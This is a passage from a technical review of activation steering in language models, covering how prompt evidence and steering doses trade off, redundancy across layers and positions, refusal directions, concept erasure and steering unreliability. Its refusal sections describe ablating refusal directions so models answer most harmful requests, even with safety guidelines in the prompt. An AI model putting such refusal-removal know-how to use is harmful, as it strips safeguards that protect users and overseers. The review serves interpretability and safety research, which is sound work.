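On this view, whether the context overrides steering depends only on how much evidence each one adds. A steering dose of −1 suppresses the persona when the prompt contains 40 examples but not when it contains 100, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount both times. An experimenter who tried only the longer prompt might wrongly conclude that the model had counteracted the steering or repaired the damage.

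Failure also comes suddenly as examples are added. At a dose of 0, the probability of the persona's answer is 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Someone who recorded only the more likely answer would see no change up to the 36th example, then a reversal. The dose has a threshold too. With 36 examples in the prompt, increasing the dose from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

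Finally, a larger dose can reverse an override. The evidence here grows with the square root of N, so the required dose grows slowly. Offsetting 64 examples takes a dose of −1, and offsetting 256 takes −5. But if doses beyond −3 no longer worked as intended, steering could offset at most 144 examples.

A related pattern appears when the outside influence is text. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a wrong answer from an external source more often when that answer was already plausible to them. An additive model predicts this, because a plausible answer has a smaller margin to overcome.

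### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five persona datasets, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona answers "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a general bias towards "Yes" would not produce the effect.

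The experimenters steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, using prompts that contained 0 to 128 examples. For each of 25 prompt lengths, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. For each dataset, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 doses and 25 lengths. To test the fit, they left out two or three neighbouring doses at a time and predicted their results from the rest.

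| Model | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for held-out probabilities, though it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that models already express readily, such as an interest in science.

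In a further task, unrelated to personas, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt had the labels swapped. Steering pushed the model towards or away from the swapped labels. The model needed many more examples than in the persona tasks, and the held-out correlation was 0.96.

Four parameters reproduce a large grid of results, which is good evidence that dose and examples trade off roughly as the equation predicts, but weaker evidence that their effects simply add. Most of the held-out doses had tested doses on either side, so the model was mainly interpolating. Any S-shaped curve with about the right crossover would also correlate strongly with probabilities that run from near 0 to near 1. A sharper test would add a term that lets the effect of the dose depend on N, and check whether its fitted coefficient is close to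 zero.

Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours that they expected the models to learn almost perfectly within 128 examples, and they steered at the layer that worked best. Their results therefore show how steering behaves when it works, but provide little evidence about how often it fails. The negative doses are the most relevant to override, because steering opposes the examples only at those doses.

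### Why steering might act on log-odds

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar rule from a simplified language model that turns each context into a vector and applies a single linear step to score every token. They assume the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly, and they steer it with a difference of means.

For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the contexts that express the concept, minus its average in the contexts that do not. Steering multiplies the token's probability by e^(m·M(z)), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The log-odds between tokens z and z′ therefore change by m·[M(z) − M(z′)], which does not depend on the prompt.

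Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 in every context that expresses the concept and 0.2 in every other context, and "No" has the remaining probability. A dose of 1 multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 4 and that of "No" by 1/4, so the odds of "Yes" rise 16-fold. This flips the answer to "Yes" if the odds started at 1 to 9, since they become 16 to 9, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 16 to 99, a 14% probability of "Yes", and the answer stays "No".

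When there are many possible tokens, the same rule implies that most tokens related to the concept become more likely as the dose grows and then less likely again, because the few with the highest M(z) take probability from them. It also implies that near a dose of zero, the model's prediction error rises with the square of the dose, so even gentle steering makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

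Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, using another language model to judge whether the concept appeared in the output. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Steering at early layers gave more erratic results, and strong steering sometimes made the model produce punctuation instead of words about the concept.

The derivation explains why log-odds are the natural scale, but it doesn't show whether later layers undo an edit, because the simplified model has no later layers. All of that model's information about the context is in the one vector that steering changes, and additivity follows from that design. In a real model, an edit at a middle layer still passes through many layers that can also use information from other sources.

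Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured log-odds in real models instead, comparing the probabilities of two opposite completions while steering Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The log-odds rose nearly linearly at low steering strengths, then curved and levelled off. On the psychopathy task, difference-of-means steering followed their fitted curve closely, with R² of 0.97 and 0.98 for the two models. But this method raised the share of answers matching the target only from 50% to 53% in Gemma and from 50% to 55% in Qwen. Vectors trained for the purpose reached 88% to 99%.

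### Where addition breaks down

In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation holds only over a limited range of doses. Bigelow and colleagues found the expected S-shaped response between −3 and +3 for the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism datasets, and between −1.5 and +1.5 for the other two. At larger doses in either direction, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even with very long prompts. If the effects simply added, a large positive dose and 128 matching examples should make the persona's answer almost certain.

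Xu and colleagues account for this with a decay factor:

log-odds = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b

β is what the unsteered activation contributes, and D(m) falls from about 1 towards 0 as the dose moves the activation away from the region covered in training. Because D(m) multiplies both β and a·m, a very large dose weakens both the prompt's contribution and its own. The formula fits well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but it has nine parameters when it covers both positive and negative doses, so a close fit is less impressive than it would be for the four-parameter equation.

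Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that rescaling activations would produce the same loss of control. When steering is strong enough, the steering vector dominates the rescaled activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Both results limit the idea that stronger steering can always restore an answer that the context has outweighed, because past some point the output no longer reflects a balance between steering and context.

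Prompt length may also weaken steering when the added text contains no opposing evidence. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a steering vector made Llama-3.1-8B put its answers in quotation marks. It worked with prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, but with one steering method, compliance fell by more than half at 16,000 tokens. On the additive view, the thousands of unquoted words could count as evidence for an unquoted answer. But a variant designed not to disturb the model's attention held up better, which suggests that the drop came from a weaker steering effect, not from more opposing evidence.

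Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 sequences, but a rule that holds for every prompt may not hold for the average. For example, two prompts with log-odds of −4 and 0 have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, or log-odds of about −1.05. If steering adds 2 to each prompt's log-odds, the probabilities become 0.12 and 0.88, which average 0.50, or log-odds of 0. The log-odds of the average probability rise by only about 1.05, although each prompt's log-odds rise by 2. A smooth average curve can also hide prompts that respond much more or less than others, or in the wrong direction.

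Steering also works only in some models and at some layers. It had no clear effect on behaviour in phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concepts non-linearly, or that their method did not find a usable direction. In the models that did respond, only one layer or a few near it had much effect. The equation has no term for the layer, so it cannot explain why the same evidence should have much more effect at layer 12 than elsewhere. Possible reasons are that later layers restore the original answer, or that the direction means something only at certain depths.

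The theory also covers only two alternatives. The sentiment task had three labels, but the experimenters tracked only the probability of the swapped label. When several answers are plausible, steering could shift probability from one answer to another that nobody intended.

### Whether steering changes a belief

Bigelow and colleagues describe both examples and steering as changing the model's belief in a concept. But the equation describes outputs, and steering can produce the right output without recreating the internal state that examples would produce.

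*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) begins with a case where an edit does change what the model computes from. The researchers trained models to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. When the researchers changed the move, the outcome changed to match, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

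Ordinary steering behaved differently. Shih and colleagues gave models ten examples of a task, such as English-to-Spanish translation, with the answers scrambled, and used steering to restore the task. If steering recreated the state produced by correct examples, copying that state from a correct prompt at the same layer should also work. But copying it at that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying the states at that layer and every later one. The successful steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking them to the natural size removed almost all of their effect.

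These were two settings chosen because steering worked well in them, but they show that a steering dose can outweigh the context by being far larger than anything the model normally produces. In that case, a fitted value of a would measure how strong an artificial intervention has to be, not how much weight the model normally gives that activation.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found another difference between steering and examples. Language models tend to reuse the grammar of a sentence they have just read, such as "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her". This tendency is stronger when the sentence is surprising because its verb usually takes the other form. In Llama models, steering vectors taken from such sentences reproduced the reuse, but not the extra effect of surprise. The vectors contained information about surprise, and editing that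 information could influence the output, but adding the unedited vectors did not make the models use it.

This does not contradict the persona equation, which includes the number of examples but not how surprising each one is. It does mean a dose equivalent to 20 ordinary examples may not be equivalent to 20 surprising ones.

### Are repeated examples redundant cues?

Each example in a persona prompt is evidence about the same question, so each is a cue to the persona in the perceptual sense. It is less clear whether the cues are independent. If they were, N equally informative examples would contribute N times as much as one, but with the exponent 1 − α they contribute less. In the illustration above, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the 36th adds only 0.08.

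One explanation is that the examples overlap. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reuses the equation and interprets α as "diminishing returns from correlated observations". The prompts were random walks through 16 words arranged in a grid or a ring, and Llama-3.1-8B had to predict a neighbouring word. The paper concludes that the model both infers the overall layout and copies word pairs it has seen. The walks revisit the same words, so some overlap is likely, but the fit alone cannot show that overlap causes the diminishing returns.

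The shape of the curve counts against the simplest version of this explanation. In the form that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali give in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), the variance formula for correlated cues makes k sources with a correlation of ρ worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 36 examples are worth 8 independent ones and 144 are worth 9.4, and no number of examples is ever worth more than 10. Under the square-root rule, going from 36 to 144 examples doubles the evidence, and it keeps growing without limit.

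If the evidence from the prompt has a ceiling, strong enough steering can outweigh a prompt of any length, but if it follows a power law, a long enough prompt eventually outweighs steering of any fixed strength. Experiments with up to 128 examples may not distinguish the two cases, because the probabilities are already close to 1 at the longer lengths.

Models also underuse evidence that does not overlap. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B read the results of a biased coin's flips. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so an ideal observer would not discount the later ones. Three flips improved the model's predictions considerably, but even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the bias. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) corrects for slow learning differently, by multiplying the number of examples by a constant. Each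 example then counts for the same fraction of its full value, however many came before it.

A direct test would vary the overlap and hold the number of examples fixed. Shao and colleagues did this with written reports instead of persona examples. Two sources each issued three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the dependence is 0.3, and one if they are exact copies.

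Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol handled independent reports almost perfectly. When the experimenters told them to count each source only once, their answers moved away from the exact probability by the amount expected if they had started with the right answer. When the reports were copies, the same instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the exact probability, so without it the model had weighted the copies wrongly.

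Strong models can therefore discount redundant evidence when they are told in the prompt how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Persona prompts don't include this information, and nobody has shown that α changes when the examples overlap more. The exponent also concerns only the examples in the prompt, not how many copies of that evidence the model holds internally. The equation would fit just as well if all of that evidence passed through a single activation.

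## Second view: untouched copies restore the behaviour

On the second view, steering fails because later layers read the copies that the edit missed and produce the original answer. Ample evidence shows that models hold such copies. Evidence that a steered model uses them to recover the original answer is harder to find, because most of the relevant experiments corrupt prompts or remove components instead of steering.

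### Recovery from corrupted prompts

Garg and Beck removed, replaced or misspelled words in prompts and studied how models still reach the right answer. They did not steer the models. They tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, reading and common-sense questions. They also trained two small attention-only models on number sequences.

The number sequences are redundant. In 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, any two neighbouring terms give the step, so a model can lose several terms and still work out the next one. The larger of the two small models, with 10 layers, was trained only on intact sequences but still got about half its answers right when 40% of the terms were corrupt. Further training on half-corrupted sequences raised that level to 90%.

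To find where the corruption mattered, Garg and Beck ran a corrupted prompt, replaced the activations at some positions with those from a clean run, and measured the change in the correct answer's score. At layer 0 of the 10-layer model, replacing an activation at a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of replacing one at an uncorrupted position. By layers 3 and 4, uncorrupted positions had the larger effect. In late layers, nearly all the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar progression, at depths that varied with the task.

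Replacing an activation that is identical in both runs changes nothing, so a large effect at a clean position means that the corruption has spread there. It does not show that the clean positions compensated for the corrupted ones. The method can detect copies that the corruption has altered, but not an independent copy that stayed intact.

The activations at the final position are more informative. In the 10-layer model, Garg and Beck compared them with those from the clean run by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed at about 0.95 across layers when the model answered correctly, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. The successful runs stayed close to the clean one throughout, whereas the disrupted activity in the mouse experiment departed from its course and then returned. The model's behaviour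 looks more like averaging over many cues, a few of them bad, than like repairing an error.

Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight attention heads from a single layer of the small model. Accuracy stayed close to normal on average, so the recovery did not generally depend on one layer's heads, though a single layer could have mattered without lowering the average much. They did not repeat the test in the pretrained models, which may also recover an answer from what they learned in training.

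A corrupted word is wrong from the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to weigh that word against the others. Steering often starts partway through the layers, when the model has already made many of its copies but has fewer layers left to use them. Recovery rates for corrupted words are therefore a poor guide to recovery rates for steering.

Once a model has copied information to a later token, changing the original may also no longer affect the output. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), three models completed "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" while the experimenters replaced activations with ones from a version about a linguist. The replacement affected the completion when made at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

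*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) traces such a transfer layer by layer. The prompts listed options, each with a marker, a name and a description, and a corrupted version swapped the names. Restoring the original activations at the name positions recovered 93% of the correct answer's lost margin at layer 12, 56% at layer 16, 17% at layer 20 and none at layer 24, by which point the markers carried the swapped information.

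Editing the names at layer 24 would therefore do nothing, because the edit would come too late. Outside a few layers around layer 16, the model mostly relied on one group of tokens at a time, so an edit can fail without any competition between copies. An experimenter might still conclude that an untouched copy had restored the original behaviour.

### When joint damage exceeds the sum

Redundancy produces a characteristic pattern when experimenters damage copies separately and then together. Suppose an answer's score of 10 depends on two copies, A and B. The table shows how much of the score is lost in three cases.

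| How the copies support the answer | Loss from damaging A | Loss from damaging B | Loss from damaging both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Each copy supplies half | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The answer needs both copies | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When either copy is enough for the answer, removing one has little effect because the other still works, so the loss from removing both exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone. When A only passes its information on to B, the answer needs both, so the loss from removing both is smaller than that sum.

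*Inside the LLM Word Factory* applies this test in Llama-2-7B to words that the experimenters split into pieces. For example, "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion" differ only in their first piece. If the middle pieces relay information about the first piece, replacing their activations with those from the other word should damage the model's representation of the whole word. The experimenters measured this damage as the drop in cosine similarity between the last piece's activation and the unsplit word's activation.

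In four-piece words, corrupting all the middle pieces together did 1.4 times as much damage as corrupting them one at a time and adding up the losses. In five-piece words, the ratio was 1.6. The joint loss in five-piece words peaked at 21%, which implies that the three separate losses add up to about 13%. The paper interprets the excess as partial redundancy, with the intact relays partly compensating when only one is corrupted.

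However, the choice of scale can also produce an excess. Near its maximum, cosine similarity falls with the square of the displacement. Two equal displacements in the same direction therefore cause four times the loss of one, or twice the sum of their separate losses, even if nothing compensates. This effect is large enough to account for the ratios of 1.4 and 1.6.

Probabilities have the same problem. In the earlier example of four cues that each add 1.5 to the log-odds, deleting one cue lowers the probability of the answer by 0.9 percentage points, and deleting two lowers it by 4.5, about 2.6 times the sum of the two individual effects. This excess appears even though the cues' contributions to the log-odds simply add, so experimenters need to measure the excess in log-odds to detect compensation between copies.

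The test for redundancy reverses when experimenters repair copies instead of damaging them. Repairing either of two redundant copies restores the whole score, so repairing both gains less than the sum of the separate gains. In the split-word experiments, copying the output of one attention head from a successful run into a failed one closed 17% of the gap between the two runs. Copying two other heads closed 7%, and copying all three closed 39%, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that the heads work together and are not interchangeable.

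*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a similar experiment on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The prompts set out game rules that gave a familiar word the opposite of its usual meaning, which weakened the models' preference for the right answer. Copying in activations from a neutral prompt at three positions recovered nearly all of the lost preference, while copying at only one or two of them recovered less. The information was therefore spread over several positions but not fully redundant, because if it had been, restoring one complete copy would have been enough. Two of the positions held the only words that differed between the prompts, so replacing their activations in early layers came close to replacing the prompt itself.

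### Steering one position or all of them

If unsteered positions could restore the original behaviour, steering only some of the positions should work badly. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random subset of positions, using directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many simpler features). In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the positions achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic text achieved by steering all of them. Steering towards fear or sadness required more positions, about 70%, to keep over 75% of the effect.

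The unsteered half did not bring the toxic text back. One likely reason is that unsteered tokens that attend to steered ones inherit part of the edit. The dose may also have been more than this task needed, because Eshraghi and colleagues kept the dose they had set for steering at every position. When they tuned it separately for each share of steered positions, the best dose rose as the share fell, which we would expect if each position contributes part of the effect.

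*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggests how much the dose depends on position. Its experiments used doses of up to 3 at all tokens, 5 at all prompt tokens, and 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama at the last prompt token alone. The limits were also 50 and 80 for steering all the generated tokens, although that covers many positions. An unedited prompt may therefore counteract steering even when every new token is steered. But these are the ranges of doses tested, and they do not measure how well the steering worked.

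The prompt also mattered most in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that fill in masked tokens over repeated steps. Steering only the prompt tokens produced most of the effect on safety measures, and steering the response tokens as well strengthened it. Steering layers 9 to 24 was nearly as effective as steering every layer, but steering only layers 25 to 32 was much less effective. An edit to the prompt in the middle layers can still affect whatever the model computes from it afterwards.

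Steering at more positions is not always more reliable. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, shifting existing tokens can reproduce the effect of adding text to the prompt. A single shift shared across several positions must satisfy more constraints to keep reproducing that effect when the input changes. The copies at different positions may each need a different edit.

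A more decisive experiment would steer each position alone and then all of them together, at the same strength, and compare the shifts in log-odds. It would also have to distinguish positions affected by an edit made elsewhere from those that are not.

### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is the best-studied case of copies along different directions. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that one direction controlled this behaviour in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, such as listing the benefits of yoga. Ablating it at every layer and token position greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests.

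The difference between the two interventions is consistent with the signal being copied in many places, since writing it once may be enough to produce a behaviour, while suppressing that behaviour may require removing every copy. But ablating the direction everywhere does not show that a narrower ablation would have failed, and all the copies it removed lay along a single direction.

With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to about 80% of test requests, but to 23% when the prompt included the model's default safety guidelines. In Qwen 7B, whose default prompt has little safety content, adding that prompt made almost no difference. The guidelines could be an untouched cue that reaches the output by another route, although further analysis in the paper suggested that their content did not fully explain the difference.

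In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for more directions that induce refusal when added and suppress it when ablated. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Combining the directions in a set without negative weights gives a cone. Directions sampled from inside it also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the cone's number of dimensions grew.

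Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore also required that ablating either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the original difference-of-means direction.

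Several directions are not necessarily several redundant copies. If any one of five copies were enough to produce a refusal, ablating one would do nothing. But ablating a single direction suppressed refusal to some extent, so the directions look more like parts of one process, or several ways of disrupting it. The search method also favours this result because it selects directions whose removal changes the behaviour, so it would miss a perfectly redundant copy.

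Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice and requests too incomplete to answer. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model explained its refusals. But the steering was strong enough to hide differences between directions. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 93% of harmless requests.

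Ablation produced larger differences. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that the models normally refused and counted how many refusals disappeared after they ablated a direction from one category or one computed from all categories together.

| Model | Refusals lost, single-category directions | Refusals lost, mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
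| Qwen-7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

Almost any direction can induce refusal, yet removing one usually leaves most refusals in place. This pattern resembles the case where either copy is enough, but it could also arise without redundant copies if different requests trigger refusal along different directions. Removing the direction for hate speech would then have little effect on a request for legal advice.

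Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety direction removed most safety refusals, while the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. This result favours separate triggers, but it is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures, where ablating the main safety direction removed only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked how many dimensions each intervention needs. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the number of directions after which adding more doesn't improve control. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough both to induce refusal and to suppress it. One direction was still enough to suppress refusal when the prompt also contained an instruction to decline harmful requests.

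The result was different when the prompt told the model to refuse every request. Wang and colleagues built a separate set of directions from refusing and compliant responses to harmless questions. In Llama, adding these directions induced refusal, with little improvement beyond three directions. Ablating even five did not reliably suppress it. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent. Ablating the directions for safety refusal did little to stop refusals that came from the instruction.

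Refusal on instruction is therefore more likely to be restored by untouched copies. The instruction stays in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it again, and Wang and colleagues ablated only the middle third of the layers. Extending the ablation to the remaining layers would test this explanation. If refusal still survived, it would be more likely that the chosen directions do not capture how the model represents the instruction.

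### Removing a concept from every direction

Concept erasure methods deal with copies along different directions more systematically. They edit activations so that a classifier can no longer recover some piece of information, such as a grammatical property. Jiang uses iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats this with a new classifier on what remains until no new classifier does better than chance. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter then checks whether the model's behaviour has changed.

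In Jiang's small networks, the two steps led to opposite conclusions. On two tasks that required tracking a changing state, ablating a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the information seemed unimportant. Removing the whole set of directions reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten pairings of task and architecture. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4%, so the networks did need the information.

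The pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance on one of these tasks after Jiang removed up to 256 directions. Classifiers could often still recover some of the information at that point. Jiang removed the directions cumulatively, so the results don't show how much removing each one alone would reduce accuracy. We would need those figures to test whether removing directions together reduces accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

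The number of directions also depends on how researchers choose them. In Jiang's two-number example, h = (y, y), ablating the first number leaves the second copy intact. A difference of means does better. If y is +1 for one group of inputs and −1 for the other, the group averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference points along d = (0.71, 0.71). The reading of h along d is 1.41y, and ablation gives

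(y, y) − 1.41y × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 0)

Ablating a single direction has removed both copies. If the copies have different errors, e₁ and e₂, the same ablation leaves ((e₁ − e₂)/2, (e₂ − e₁)/2), which still contains no information about y.

Ablating the difference between two averages makes the averages equal along every direction. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the same with the smallest possible change to the activations, and also works for concepts with more than two values. Ablating a single well-chosen direction can therefore work even when there are copies along different directions at the same position. This may be why Joad and colleagues' mixed direction removed many more refusals than most of their single-category directions.

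The guarantee covers only the layer and the kinds of prompt used to compute the averages, and a later layer can write the information again from another position. The model may also store the concept in a non-linear form that comparing averages would not detect.

Even when information survives, the model may not use it. In one of Jiang's tasks, a transformer had to track how deeply brackets were nested. Ablating one direction reduced its accuracy by close to a third, although a new classifier could still read the depth perfectly. The later layers did not make full use of the intact copy at the same position.

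Refusal shows a similar separation. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens after it. Some prompts suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful, so the information needed to restore the refusal was present but did not restore it.

### When one pathway carries the decision

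If a model gathers its evidence into one narrow pathway before producing its output, steering that pathway can be enough, however many copies of the evidence exist earlier in the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for such a pathway by tracing how refusal steering spreads through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of attention heads and MLPs, and ranked the connections between them by how much of the steering effect each carried.

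To check the ranking, Cheng and colleagues kept the steered values in the top-ranked connections and set all the others to their unsteered values. With about 10% of the connections steered, the models still showed 85% of the full shift in log-odds. This is close to a direct test of whether untouched copies restore the behaviour, and the unsteered 90% of connections did little to restore the original response.

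In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared steering vectors from three methods. One vector was a difference of means, another came from training the model to predict suitable responses, and the third came from training it to prefer one kind of response over another. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits (the sets of connections that carried the effect) overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

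These results offer another explanation for the many refusal directions. Different vectors applied at the same layer can feed the same later components, so finding several effective directions does not imply that the model has several mechanisms. Redundancy can even make steering more robust. A vector kept most of its effect when the experimenters set a random 40% of its entries to zero.

They also tested whether steering works by changing which tokens the model attends to. Fixing every attention pattern at its unsteered value reduced the steering effect by only 9% on average, while fixing the information that attention carries reduced it by 64%. Most of the steering effect survived even though the models attended to much the same positions as before, including any that held unedited copies.

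However, Cheng and colleagues traced the circuits only on prompts where steering changed the response. Untouched copies may have restored the original behaviour on the excluded prompts. The study also covered only refusal, with all the vectors applied at a layer where steering worked well. Tracing the failed runs in the same way would show whether the missing effect went through connections outside the circuit or never reached the circuit.

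## Third view: the chosen direction is at fault

On the third view, most steering failures begin with the edit itself. If its effect never reaches the components that determine the answer, the model has nothing to undo. The direction may be a poor estimate of the concept, the concept may not lie along a straight line, or the steering strength may push activations outside the range that later layers learned to process. None of these explanations requires a second copy of the information.

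### How often steering moves answers the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and behaviour. For each question, they appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at layer 13, and subtracted one activation from the other. They averaged 250 of these differences to get the steering vector. They added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in log-odds between the two answers.

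Steering made the intended answer more likely on average across all the datasets, but less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. An untouched copy can shrink the effect of steering but should not reverse it, unless a noisy copy has a negative weight. Reversals therefore favour the third view. However, the count includes reversals of any size. In a dataset where steering does almost nothing, tiny random shifts would make the intended answer less likely on about half the questions.

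*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis released in 2026, rules out the simplest explanation, a shortage of training examples. In most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500.

Changing the prompts did not help either. Braun compared seven prompt types for eliciting the behaviour, which used instructions, worked examples, appended answers or combinations of these. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, yet with every prompt type 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way. The same datasets were easy or hard to steer with every prompt type. Individual questions were much less consistent, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects were negatively correlated across questions. If evidence in the question were overriding the edit, the same questions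 should be hard to steer with every vector.

The reliability of steering also depends on the behaviour being steered. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits, with an average score of 90.8 compared with 87.9 for prompting. It did far worse at imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 compared with 88.7. A single direction may be enough to strengthen a disposition the model already has, but not to supply everything it needs to imitate a particular person.

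### Agreement among the training differences

To see why some datasets are easier to steer, Braun and colleagues measured how well the individual training differences agree with their average. For a difference Δ and a steering vector s, the cosine similarity is

cos(Δ, s) = (Δ·s) / (|Δ| |s|)

where |Δ| is the length of Δ. Directional agreement is the mean of this value over all the training pairs.

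Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and the cosine between each difference and the average is 9/(3.16 × 3) = 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32. All four differences are equally long, but the second average is a third as long as the first because the larger components, 3 and −3, cancel out.

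Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Cancellation also left the steering vector shorter than a typical difference, which was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, the mean cosine would be the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

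Cancellation leaves datasets with low agreement with shorter vectors. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its own length, so they steered these datasets more weakly, which would reduce the effect even if the direction were perfect. Weaker steering is a harder way to explain the link with reversals, since it should shrink a shift without changing its sign.

The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction:

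d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean readings for the intended and unintended answers, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. If the means are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. If the readings are normally distributed, 2% of the "unintended" activations lie past the midpoint between the means in the first case and 31% in the second. When the groups overlap as much as in the second case, a position along the line is weak evidence of which answer the model is representing.

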